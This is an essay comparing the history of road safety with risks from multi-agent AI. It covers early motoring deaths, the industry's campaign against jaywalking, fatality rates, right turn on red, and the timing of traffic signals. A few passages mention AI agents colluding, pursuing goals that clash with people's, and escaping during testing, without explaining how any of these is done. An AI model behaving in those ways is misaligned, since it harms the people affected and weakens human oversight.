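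Roads also depended on the fact that a person can drive only one car at a time, a limit nobody had to write into law. Other parts of society rely on similar limits. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Restaurants hardly needed a rule against this when each booking took a phone call.

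This list has its own weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged, and they deliberately left out nearly all the benefits of having many agents. They also expect plain miscoordination to ease as agents become more capable, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because such agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's. So the objection is weaker for conventions such as keeping right than for problems such as speeding, where drivers can gain by breaking the rule.

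### Gates in 2026

Bill Gates compared AI to the early motor car in a 2023 essay, but by August 2026 he was much less relaxed. He wrote in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) that comparisons with earlier technological transitions mislead. The move from farm work to office work took generations and created new jobs that needed human thinking, while AI can take over the thinking itself. CTV News' *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* reports that he expects AI to hit law, medicine, software and manufacturing within roughly a decade.

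That argument is mainly about work, not traffic rules or whether agents from different developers can coordinate, and it doesn't show that Gates has given up his comparison with cars. But it does weaken the comfort he took from the comparison, since speed limits and seat belts also took generations to arrive. In 2023 Gates opposed a pause in AI development. He now says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he doesn't expect one. He told Axios, in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that the present course carried "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

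His remedy is close to the argument for early rules. He wants new national bodies and an international organisation modelled partly on aviation regulation, with elements of nuclear inspection and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He argues that these will take years to build, so governments should start before a crisis forces them to improvise.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor might answer

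Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply, to Gates as well as to Hammond and colleagues, that fast software can still be adopted slowly. An agent may be able to negotiate a contract in a second, but a firm still has to decide whether to let it sign one, and firms make such decisions slowly when mistakes are expensive.

The growth of agents in 2026 weakens this reply somewhat. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from people, and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that loading a web page isn't a serious decision, and that a large percentage rise may start from a small base. But they have already conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse or agents that escape during testing.

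Slow adoption also does little about shared errors. If every hospital in a country ends up using the same model, they will all share its errors, even if adoption takes ten years. To address this, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on other parts of their programme, such as preventing any one company from becoming too powerful and making society better able to absorb failures.

### The facts in dispute

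Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **Did crashes really correct the rules of the road?** The hopeful reading needs cases in which a crash led to a better rule and the better rule prevented further crashes. If the important rules came from conferences, engineers and legislators working to their own timetable, the argument for early rule-making gains.
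- **Do AI agents fail together?** If their errors are as scattered as those of drivers, people can learn from them one at a time. Shared models, shared data and infectious messages would make that harder.
- **Do repairs arrive in time, and do they hold?** An overnight update helps only if it removes the fault and the next model doesn't bring it back.
- **Who notices?** A failure between two agents may be much harder to see than a wrecked car.

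## Early motoring deaths, the first rules and the fall in the death rate

There is little evidence that any of the first motoring deaths changed the law. If crashes led officials to correct the rules of the road, we would expect some sign of it in these cases, because each was a novelty and officials had time to investigate.

### The first deaths and the first rules

Mary Ward, an Irish scientist, died in August 1869 when she fell from an experimental steam car and it ran over her. Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* lists her as the first person to die from riding in a car and Bridget Driscoll as the first pedestrian killed by one. Driscoll was crossing the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London on 17 August 1896 when a car giving demonstration rides hit her at about 4 miles per hour.

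Her inquest lasted six hours and did not settle how fast the car was going. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, witnesses compared its speed to a fire engine's, while the driver, Arthur Edsall, said he had been doing 4 mph. His passenger alleged that Edsall had altered the engine to make the car go faster, but a cab driver who examined the car thought it couldn't go above 4.5 mph. The coroner hoped such a thing would never happen again. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and nobody prosecuted Edsall.

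Edsall had been driving for three weeks, and according to Allianz's *100 Years of Car Insurance* (2018), nobody had told him which side of the road to use. Start Rescue's *First Ever UK Road Fatality 1896* says he was unsure whether to keep left or right. British law had required traffic to keep left since 1835, so the rule existed but Edsall had not been taught it. Training and testing drivers was the obvious remedy, but Britain had no compulsory driving test until 1935.

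Parliament was relaxing the rules when Driscoll died. An Act of 1896 raised the speed limit from 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns to 14 mph, as This Day in Automotive History's *August 17, 1896* notes. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised it again, to 20 mph, and introduced number plates, driving licences and an offence of reckless driving. Number plates let the police find out whose car had hit someone, but anyone old enough could buy a licence.

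In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss had stepped off a streetcar and turned to help a woman down when an electric taxi struck him. He died the next morning. Four years later the city had a traffic plan by William Phelps Eno, which covered rules for driving, signs, hand signals, licences and speed limits. Roads & Bridges, a highway trade magazine, traces Eno's interest to horse-drawn carriages, so the plan doesn't seem to have been a response to deaths like Bliss's. Cars killed only 117 people in the United States in 1903. Eno's plan better supports the argument for early rules, since he wrote much of a traffic code before most Americans had seen a car crash.

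### Many deaths, few records

Crashes soon became common. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 36 US deaths in 1900, 1,174 in 1909, 12,155 in 1920 and 31,204 in 1930. Its figures for the 1920s add up to about 200,000. In cities, roughly three out of four victims were pedestrians, and 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* reports that half of those pedestrians were under 16.

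Officials recorded surprisingly little about crashes, even though the danger was obvious. According to Roads & Bridges, twenty states in the mid-1920s didn't require anyone to collect crash data, and many others had no systematic way of doing so. When Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called national conferences on road safety, a committee that set out to find the causes of crashes decided the task was far harder than it had expected and needed a permanent research body. A state without records could not easily tell whether its response to a notorious crash had worked.

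### Who decided what the crashes meant

Because records were lacking, people could dispute who was to blame. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) argues that the American motor industry won that dispute in the 1920s, and that this changed what city streets were for.

Before then, most city people thought of a street as a public space where they could walk and their children could play. A motorist who drove faster than a horse was responsible for whatever happened. Judges mostly defended pedestrians' rights, and juries usually made the car's owner pay. People who saw streets this way concluded from the crashes that cars should be slowed down. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph, and many local limits were lower.

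Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some people proposed building them into the car. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 mph. Local motor businesses paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by seven to one. But when a magazine surveyed police chiefs a few years later, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

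According to Norton, the Cincinnati vote frightened the industry into promoting a different lesson from the same crashes, that pedestrians should keep out of the way. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the word "jaywalker" to anyone who crossed away from a corner. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" had meant someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts gave offenders cards explaining that the old way of crossing had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn. At a safety parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

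The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, sent newspapers blank forms for recording local crashes. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms came back, one of its leaders, George Graham, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen".

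A count of crashes would not reveal this failure of accident feedback. People noticed the deaths, and newspapers recorded many of them, but an interested party supplied the explanation. AI developers may be in a similar position when they hold the only full record of what their agents did.

Los Angeles then wrote the industry's explanation into law. Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, drafted the city's traffic ordinance for a commission dominated by motor interests. The ordinance took effect in January 1925 and required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules on the radio. At first, police blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. The ordinance became a model for other cities.

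It did give pedestrians one right against cars, which was to make drivers stop by raising a hand where there was no signal. Few people tried it, and the *Los Angeles Times* explained that "nobody was hurt" because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. Although the written rule gave pedestrians priority, by convention they waited for cars, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver.

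Slowing cars or restricting pedestrians might have reduced deaths on city streets. As with the choice between driving on the left or the right, the rising death toll made it more urgent to choose a rule but didn't show which was better. Here, though, the two sides cared a great deal about the choice, because one rule would limit drivers' speed and the other would limit pedestrians' freedom to use the road.

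### What other historians say

Older accounts gave the public more of the credit than Norton does. Scott Bottles concluded from the history of Los Angeles that "the public decided" to make room for cars, and John Rae wrote of Americans' love affair with them. Clay McShane came closer to Norton, putting more weight on city planners and motoring groups who wanted to rebuild cities around the car. A reviewer in the journal *Isis* judged that Norton had convincingly shown that interest groups, not an irresistible technology, decided how people would use cars (reproduced in Automobile and American Life, 2009). Historians can still object that the struggle over streets began earlier, since cities had been giving them over to electric streetcars before the motor age.

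Norton's evidence is strongest on the industry's aims, which its leaders stated in speeches and trade journals. How much difference they made is harder to establish. Americans registered 9.2 million motor vehicles in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1930, so many people who had once seen the street as pedestrians now also saw it as drivers. The automobile club's organiser in Los Angeles admitted that pedestrian control was not very hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Cincinnati's voters had rejected speed governors before most of the national campaign, though after a well-funded local one.

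Historians also disagree about how much Americans minded the deaths. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) describes research by Itai Vardi, who found that early "moral panic" gave way to calm acceptance. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns against concluding that people in the 1920s tolerated the deaths just because they didn't respond as later safety experts would have. They responded mainly by trying to control how people behaved.

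### How far the death rate fell

Americans drove about 60 times as far in 2025 as in 1921, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of whether the roads became safer. The usual measure divides deaths by exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could occur. For roads, exposure is the total distance travelled by all vehicles, measured in vehicle miles. In 1921 there were 13,253 deaths in about 55 billion vehicle miles, or 24.08 deaths per 100 million.

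| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 3.43 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The figures up to 2024 are from FHWA. The 2025 figure, the latest for a full year, is from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published in April 2026. At the 1921 death rate, Americans' driving in 2025 would have killed about 800,000 people. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026 and a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier. The half-year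 rate isn't comparable with a full-year rate, because the rate tends to be higher in the second half.

The early figures are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* treats 1923 as the first year with an estimate of miles driven and gives a death rate of 18.65 for that year, while the FHWA gives 21.02. This difference is small compared with the overall fall of about 95 per cent.

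The timing of the fall makes it hard to credit a single reform. Between 1921 and 1961 the death rate fell by an average of 3.9 per cent a year. Over the 40 years after 1966, when Congress first provided for car safety standards, it fell by 3.3 per cent a year. The decline has stalled more recently, and the estimated rate for 2025 is slightly above the 2014 rate.

### Why it fell

The death rate is the product of two other quantities:

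deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

The death rate in 2025 was about one twenty-second of the rate in 1921. That fall could have come, for example, from crashes becoming about 4.7 times rarer and about 4.7 times less deadly, or from crashes staying as frequent but becoming 22 times less deadly. Only crash frequency is evidence of whether road users learned to coordinate, and even that also counts crashes that involve no other road user, such as a car hitting a tree.

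Rules mainly reduced how often people crashed, though speed limits also made crashes less severe. One of the clearest effects came from the national speed limit of 55 mph, which Congress set in early 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis. Deaths fell by 16 per cent that year, while miles driven fell by only 2.5 per cent. The crisis also changed driving in other ways, so the limit doesn't account for the whole drop in deaths.

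Roads became safer. According to Roads & Bridges, many roads of the 1920s still had a high crown (a hump along the middle) from the days of horse-drawn traffic, which encouraged drivers to stay near the centre, close to oncoming cars. Engineers flattened the crowns, widened lanes and later separated opposing traffic. On a divided highway, drivers rely on a barrier instead of the convention that oncoming drivers keep to their own side.

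Better brakes, headlights and windscreen wipers helped drivers avoid crashes, while seat belts and airbags helped them survive. Medicine affected only survival. An ambulance that reaches an injured driver in time lowers the death rate without preventing the crash or improving anyone's driving.

Driver experience may have mattered most at the start. The number of registered motor vehicles in the United States rose nearly twentyfold between 1910 and 1920, so most drivers in 1920 had probably not been driving for long. As growth slowed, the average driver became more experienced, whether or not the rules changed.

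In 2020 Americans drove 11 per cent less because of the pandemic, but deaths rose by 7 per cent and the death rate went from 1.11 to 1.34. Experience does not explain the rise. The roads, cars and laws were much the same as the year before, so people probably drove differently on the emptier roads. This suggests that safety can be lost within months when it depends on how people behave.

The death rate can also fall if pedestrians give up using the street, since fewer of them die there even if it is no safer to walk in. The rate per vehicle mile counts the distance people drive but not the distance they walk or cycle, so it can fall while some road users do worse. This happened in 2025, when cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026).

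National death rates alone don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the long fall, so they don't show that drivers adapting to one another caused most of it.

### From blaming drivers to changing cars

For about forty years, American policymakers focused on preventing crashes through the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises how Norton divides the subject into periods, says that they blamed crashes on reckless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads. They focused much less on how cars injured people during a crash.

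Confidence in the three Es weakened in the 1960s. Between 1961 and 1966, annual deaths rose from about 36,000 to nearly 51,000, and the rate per mile also rose. William Haddon, a physician, treated crash injuries as a public health problem. He divided a crash into the stages before, during and after the impact, and asked what people could change about the person, the vehicle and the surroundings at each stage. This approach could make driving safer without getting every driver to stop making mistakes. If a driver misjudges a bend and crashes, for example, a clearer warning might have prevented the crash, a seat belt might keep him alive through it, and a faster ambulance might save him afterwards.

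The lawyer Ralph Nader took a similar case to the public in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling cars they could have made safer. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed one Act that allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and another that pressed states to run road safety programmes. Haddon became the first head of the new federal safety agency.

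This is the best large-scale example of deaths leading to reform, but the deaths alone don't explain its timing. In 1937 nearly 38,000 people died and the death rate per mile was two and a half times as high as in 1966, yet Congress set no standards for cars. By 1966 there was also a theory of what to change, a well-known critic and a corporate scandal. The reforms were meant to limit harm rather than improve coordination. A seat belt protects people when drivers fail to agree who goes first, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

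NHTSA's national fatality data go back only to 1975, when the death rate had already fallen by 86 per cent from its 1921 level. The database covers every crash on a US public road in which somebody dies within 30 days, so researchers can compare states and look for patterns that no single police force would see. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on good national data, but without them it is difficult to say which changes had worked.

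### Right turn on red

While the government was building that database, more states began letting drivers turn right at a red light after stopping and giving way, unless a sign prohibited it. This made part of the road more dangerous. California had allowed the turn since 1937, but most eastern states hadn't. After the oil crisis, a 1975 federal energy law required states to allow it to save fuel, according to Automotive Dive's *Right turns on red puts pedestrians at risk, Mineta study says*. By 1980 every state did, with New York City as the main exception. An earlier study had estimated that allowing the turn saved the average right-turning driver 4.6 seconds.

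The federal road safety regulator paid for *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981), which compared accidents before and after the change in New York State (excluding New York City), Ohio, Wisconsin and New Orleans. The researchers processed records of 123,530 pedestrian accidents and 64,296 bicycle accidents, including some from Los Angeles, where the rule was long established. Police records did not always show whether the light had been red, so the researchers counted every case in which a vehicle turning right at a signal hit someone. Before the change, nearly all of these turns would have been on green.

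These accidents rose in all four places, by 43 to 107 per cent for pedestrians and 72 to 123 per cent for cyclists. The increases began when the law took effect, on three different dates across the four places, and accidents involving other manoeuvres at signals did not rise in the same way. That makes it hard to attribute the increases to the weather, heavier traffic or a general rise in accidents.

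Preusser and colleagues also read more than 1,000 police reports on crashes during right turns on red, and found a recurring misunderstanding. The driver stopped, looked left for a gap in the traffic and pulled out. In 67 per cent of the pedestrian cases and 75 per cent of the bicycle cases, the victim was coming from the driver's right. Pedestrians often said that they had seen the car stopped at the light and had not expected it to move. Neither the driver nor the pedestrian wanted a collision, but they miscoordinated because the pedestrian expected the car to stay stopped when the driver was about to turn.

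Los Angeles drivers had been turning right on red for about forty years, yet crashes during these turns still made up 2.7 per cent of the city's pedestrian accidents, a higher share than in any of the three states. The comparison isn't exact, because traffic lights are more common in a dense city than across a whole state. But it gives no support to the idea that drivers and pedestrians would work the problem out between them as they got used to the rule.

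The overall harm was small. Right turns on red accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of pedestrian and bicycle accidents, and few victims died, because the cars were moving slowly. Streetsblog's *It's Time for Cities to Rethink Right Turns on Red* (2018) cites a later federal report that put the deaths at about 84 a year. The blog Jabberwocking objects that newer studies have found virtually no effect on accident rates. Both findings could be right if those studies measured total accidents. In the three states, right-turn accidents at signals rose from 1.47 to 2.28 per cent of all pedestrian accidents, and a change that small could easily go undetected amid normal yearly variation.

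States largely kept the rule. Some cities have restricted it, and many places put up signs at particular junctions after collisions or where there are many pedestrians, so accidents did lead to some local changes. Keeping the rule elsewhere may be reasonable, since Preusser and colleagues did not weigh the accidents against the time and fuel saved. But the rule benefits drivers, and the people it injures are mostly pedestrians and cyclists. Finding and explaining the fault was not enough to remove it, because somebody still had to decide that the victims' safety was worth the delay to drivers.

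### How far crashes corrected the rules

Among early road reforms, the painted centreline comes closest to the hopeful pattern. In 1917 a truck ran June McCarroll, a Californian doctor, off the road, and she thought of painting a line to separate opposing traffic. After the local chamber of commerce and the county board turned her down, she painted a line herself and campaigned through the state's women's clubs until California adopted the idea. Research in the 1940s confirmed that centrelines kept drivers on their own side. But Roads & Bridges notes that some people credit Edward Hines, a Michigan road commissioner who is said to have had the idea in 1911 after following a leaking milk truck.

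McCarroll got the idea from a near miss, but turning it into a rule took years of campaigning. The rules were "corrected by crashes" in the sense that deaths and injuries made people want safer roads and sometimes showed them what to change, but crashes did not determine which rules were adopted. Eno was thinking about carriages, Congress wanted to save fuel, and carmakers wanted room for their customers. When crashes did lead to a remedy, it often took decades, and the people with the most influence over how crashes were explained also had a good deal of influence over who had to change.

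## Traffic signals: how colours and timings were settled

Traffic signals show in more detail which corrections came from accidents and which did not. Their colours are largely a convention, but a yellow light can be too short for some drivers to obey, even if everyone understands what it means.

### A railway signal in the street

London's first traffic signal was a response to road deaths. TfL, the city's transport authority, says more than 1,000 people a year were dying on London's roads in 1868, before there were any cars. The police tried the signal at a junction outside the Houses of Parliament. Speeding carriages had recently killed a policeman and badly injured two MPs there, according to the newsletter Origins of Everything.

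John Peake Knight, a railway manager, based the first traffic lights on the semaphore signals that train drivers already obeyed. From 9 December 1868 a constable raised the device's arms to the horizontal for "halt" and lowered them to 45 degrees for "go". After dark he lit a gas lamp and used a lever to turn its red or green glass towards the traffic. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Chaotic Traffic From Horse-Drawn Carriages Inspired the World's First Traffic Lights*, *The Times* welcomed the device because pedestrians had until then relied on a policeman waving his arm.

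About a month later, leaking gas exploded and seriously burned the constable on duty. The Jersey Evening Post notes that in some accounts he died. The authorities removed the signal, and Britain did not try again until about 1925, more than half a century later. London drew too broad a lesson from the explosion, giving up the arms and the colours when the fault was in the gas supply.

### Why green means "go"

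Red signalled danger on English roads before railways used it for "stop". FHWA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when locomotives ran along roads, the law required a flagman to walk ahead with red flags and lanterns. Railways kept red when they moved to their own tracks.

Railways at first used green for "caution" and white for "go". Streets.mn's *Traffic Signal Trivia* (2014) describes two problems with this. If the red glass fell out of a signal, the bare lamp behind it shone white, which meant "go". Drivers could also mistake the growing number of ordinary white lights near the tracks for signals. Mental Floss' *The Reason Traffic Lights Are Red, Yellow, and Green* adds a legend that drivers mistook stars for signals.

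Railways therefore moved green to "go", adopted yellow for "caution" and stopped using white. A signal that lost its red glass still showed white, but white no longer meant "go". According to Streets.mn, a missing lens "supposedly" caused a crash around 1914, though this is hearsay. Engineers could have found the flaw without a crash by asking what the signal would show if each part failed. The same question applies to signals that go dark when they lose power, which have since caused trouble for robotaxis.

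White was a bad colour for "go" in any lamp that made its other colours with tinted glass, so the choice of colours was not completely arbitrary.

### The third light and Garrett Morgan

American cities began installing electric traffic signals in the 1910s. Cleveland is usually credited with the first, in 1914, and Detroit with the first three-colour signal, in 1920, according to *Evolution of the MUTCD* (Hawkins, 1992), a history of US standards for signs and signals. William Potts, a Detroit police officer who had studied electrical engineering, added the yellow light. He couldn't patent it because he worked for the city, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight*.

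Yellow dealt with a problem in two-colour signals. If red and green switch at the same instant, one stream of traffic starts while the other is still crossing. A committee of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety complained in its *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924) that sudden signal changes left pedestrians stranded in the middle of the street.

Popular histories often credit Garrett Morgan, a Black inventor in Cleveland, with solving this problem. Wexler, in *Stop, Go, Caution*, says Morgan designed a signal with three lights after he saw a bad accident. Live Science's *Who Invented the Traffic Light?* calls his signal electric and automatic. But Morgan's patent, granted in November 1923, describes a T-shaped post with movable arms that an officer worked by hand. The patent came nine years after Cleveland's electric signal and three years after Detroit's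 third colour.

The patent did contain a good idea, which was to let the officer stop traffic in every direction before letting either street go. Morgan explained that this gave vehicles time to leave the junction, and that accidents often happened because waiting drivers were too eager to start. Whether or not he had seen a particular crash, he designed this feature to prevent a recurring kind of crash. Modern signals do the same with an "all-red" interval of about a second, when nobody has a green light.

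### When green meant "stop"

For about a decade, American cities chose their own signal colours. In 1920 New York put up signal towers on Fifth Avenue, a gift from John Harriss, a millionaire physician. Sources disagree about which colour let traffic on the avenue go. De Felitta, in *Fifth Avenue and 42nd St*, quotes a *New York Times* history in which white did, and green stopped avenue traffic so that crosstown traffic could go. Roads & Bridges' *Retro reflection* gives the same meaning for green, but dates the tower to 1916 and says that amber let avenue traffic go and red stopped everyone. In a 1920 press report, reproduced in Stuff Nobody Cares About's *Old New York In Photos #154*, red let avenue traffic go. That report described a 30-day trial, so the police may have changed the colours afterwards.

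In all three versions, at least some colours indicated which street could go, whichever street the driver was on. Drivers on Fifth Avenue and 42nd Street could see the same green light and have to do opposite things. According to Roads & Bridges, a driver could get a ticket for going through a green light. FHWA describes a similar system in other cities, where green let east-west traffic go and yellow let north-south traffic go.

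Systems like these could work well for drivers who knew them, but visitors might misread a familiar colour. New Yorkers could have the same problem at home. In 1924 Harry Robbins complained to the *New York Times* that the street signals contradicted what thousands of subway and railway passengers already knew, which was that green meant "go", orange "caution" and red "stop". *Old New York in Photos #19* (Stuff Nobody Cares About, 2012) quotes his letter, in which he argues from what people already knew rather than from crashes. That shared knowledge made the railway colours what Schelling called a focal point.

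Roads & Bridges says New York adopted the railway colour meanings in 1924. Design You Trust's *Stunning Photographs of Bronze Traffic Signal Towers in New York City* (2024) dates the change to April 1925, when a city law reduced the system to red for "stop" and green for "go".

The position of the lights also varied, because some early signals used two bulbs to serve all four directions. The top bulb shone through red glass to the north and south and through green glass to the east and west, so red was at the top for some drivers and at the bottom for others. In 1927 a committee of municipal officials agreed to put red at the top everywhere, so that people travelling between cities would know what to expect.

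### How committees agreed on a standard

Crashes motivated national efforts to set standards. At Hoover's 1924 conference on road safety, the engineering committee recommended red for "stop", green for "proceed" and yellow for "caution". The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of Committee on Construction and Engineering* also proposed purple for crossroads, which didn't last, and recorded that one member, a Mr White, disagreed with the colour recommendations.

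Engineers then used questionnaires to collect information from more than 100 cities in 35 states, home to over 33 million people. They asked city officials for facts and local committees for opinions. They also asked what defects had made cities abandon equipment, so they did learn from failures, but mainly from people who had seen them. From the answers, the American Engineering Council's *Street Traffic Signs, Signals, and Markings* (1929) concluded that differences in the use and meaning of signals caused "great hazard and delay". The council's committee included employees of General Electric and the signal maker Crouse-Hinds, and motoring and streetcar organisations paid part of the cost.

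The committee had to consider how drivers would interpret each light as well as what it officially meant. It advised against showing yellow between red and green because waiting drivers would probably take it as a signal to start. It recommended showing yellow only after green, to mean "stop" unless a vehicle was too close to stop safely.

A 1930 manual for city streets recommended three colours but allowed two, with an all-red interval between greens. In 1935 the first Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which covered both cities and country roads, removed that choice. Hawkins recounts that it made three colours standard on the grounds that two lenses could not satisfactorily serve the purpose of the yellow light. The manual became an American Standard that November, fifteen years after Detroit's signal, and a 1968 treaty covered signs and signals internationally.

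Some parts of the new standard rested on research. Engineers tested which sign colours drivers could see, and the manual specified yellow stop signs with black or red lettering, although a red light meant "stop". State highway officials had rejected red signs in 1924 because they were hard to see in the dark. Other parts rested on judgement. Under one of the manual's tests, a junction needed at least 1,000 vehicles an hour for eight hours to justify a signal. According to FHWA, the early thresholds came mostly from agreement among practising engineers, and as far as is known no research supported changes to them until the 1970s. A rule that lowered the thresholds to 70 per cent in some places was a compromise between state highway departments, which wanted more signals in small towns, and cities, which didn't want to have to install so many.

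The 1935 manual also listed "accident hazard" as a reason to install a signal, so crash records played a clearer part in deciding where signals went than what their colours meant.

### How long a yellow light should last

The American Engineering Council's definition let a driver continue through yellow if it was too late to stop, but it did not set how long yellow should last. If yellow is too short, some drivers cannot obey the signal. At General Motors' research laboratories, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin analysed this in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (1960), using theory and observations of drivers.

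Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when the light turns yellow. The driver takes time *t* to react and then slows at a steady rate *a*. The car travels *vt* before the driver brakes and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the driver keeps going instead, the car covers *vY* during a yellow light lasting *Y* seconds. When *vY* is shorter than the stopping distance, there is a stretch of road between the two where the driver is too close to stop and too far away to reach the junction before red. Engineers call this the dilemma zone. It disappears when the two distances are equal, and dividing both by *v* gives the standard formula:

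*Y* = *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

For a driver who reacts in 1 second, travels at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) and brakes at 3.05 metres per second squared, yellow should last 1 + 13.4/6.1, or about 3.2 seconds. The car needs about 43 metres to stop. If yellow lasted only 2.5 seconds, the driver could cover 33.5 metres before red, leaving a dilemma zone more than 9 metres long. A driver 38 metres away when yellow began could not stop in time at that rate of braking and would reach the junction about a third of a second after the light turned red.

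After reaching a junction 15 metres wide, a car 5 metres long travelling at 30 mph needs another 1.5 seconds to clear it. When the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), the profession's main American body, put the formula in its 1965 handbook as the minimum length of yellow, it included a second equation that allowed for this time. Signals can provide it through a longer yellow or an all-red interval. However, Kittelson's *How Long Should a Yellow Light Be* explains that a longer yellow reduces the number of vehicles a junction can handle, and may encourage drivers who know the junction to run the red light, though the research on this is not definite.

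Crash data suggest that these times affect safety. In *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals*, Retting, Chapline and Williams (2002) randomly assigned 122 junctions to an experimental group or a control group. Engineers changed the yellow and all-red times at 40 junctions in the experimental group to match ITE's proposed values. Over the next three years, reported crashes fell by 8 per cent relative to the control group, injury crashes by 12 per cent and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists by 37 per cent. The 8 per cent fall could more easily be due to chance than the other two. Because the yellow and all-red times changed together, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

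An effect of that size would be very hard to notice at any one junction. Where there were ten crashes a year, an 8 per cent fall would prevent less than one a year. A local engineer could read the crash reports for years without learning that a signal was badly timed, but could find the fault in minutes with the formula and a stopwatch.

### The turning driver

The formula wrongly assumes that a driver who doesn't stop will keep going at the same speed. A driver about to turn has to slow down first, so he takes longer to reach the junction.

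Suppose a driver travelling at 30 mph needs to slow to 15 mph to turn left. When the light turns yellow, he is just under 43 metres from the junction, slightly too close to stop. He reacts for 1 second, brakes to 15 mph in another 2.2 seconds and covers the last 7 metres or so in 1.1 seconds. He reaches the junction after 4.3 seconds, but the standard formula gives a yellow light of only 3.2 seconds, so he runs a red light despite driving sensibly.

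If *u* is the speed at which the driver enters the junction, the time he needs is:

*Y* = *t* + (*v* − *u*)/*a* + *u*/(2*a*)

The second term is the time he spends slowing down, and the third is the time he spends travelling at the lower speed. If he doesn't slow down, *u* equals *v* and the equation becomes the standard formula.

According to slides from ITE (2023), Gazis, Herman and Maradudin noted limitations of their formula in 1960, including turning vehicles and long vehicles such as lorries. ITE put the formula in its handbook five years after that warning. Maradudin later wrote to ITE to say that engineers could not apply it to turning lanes.

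A traffic ticket finally started the correction. In 2013 a red-light camera in Oregon caught the wife of Mats Järlström, as The News Wheel's *Oregon Engineer's New Traffic Light Timing Formula Means Longer Yellow Lights* recounts. Järlström, who had a background in electrical engineering, looked into how engineers timed yellow lights and worked out an equation that allowed for slowing down. Oregon's engineering board fined him $500 for publicly criticising the timing of traffic lights without an engineering licence, according to the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula* (2020). The institute represented him, and the state later admitted that it had violated his rights.

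Järlström and three colleagues took their case to an ITE expert panel in August 2019, as The Drive's *It Turns Out Yellow Traffic Lights May Not Be Long Enough* reports. In February 2020 ITE announced that it had voted for a new formula, and the guidelines it published in March used an extended equation for left turns. *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (Brenneis, 2020) says ITE based the change on Järlström's work. The change came about sixty years after the original paper noted the limitation.

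The camera probably mattered because it recorded an error that road users had been compensating for. When a turning car enters a second late, drivers on the other road usually wait for it to clear, so there is no crash to report. A police officer may not notice, or may let it go. The camera measured the delay, and the resulting fine gave Järlström a reason to check the calculation. Persuading the profession still took him seven years, even though his argument used only school physics.

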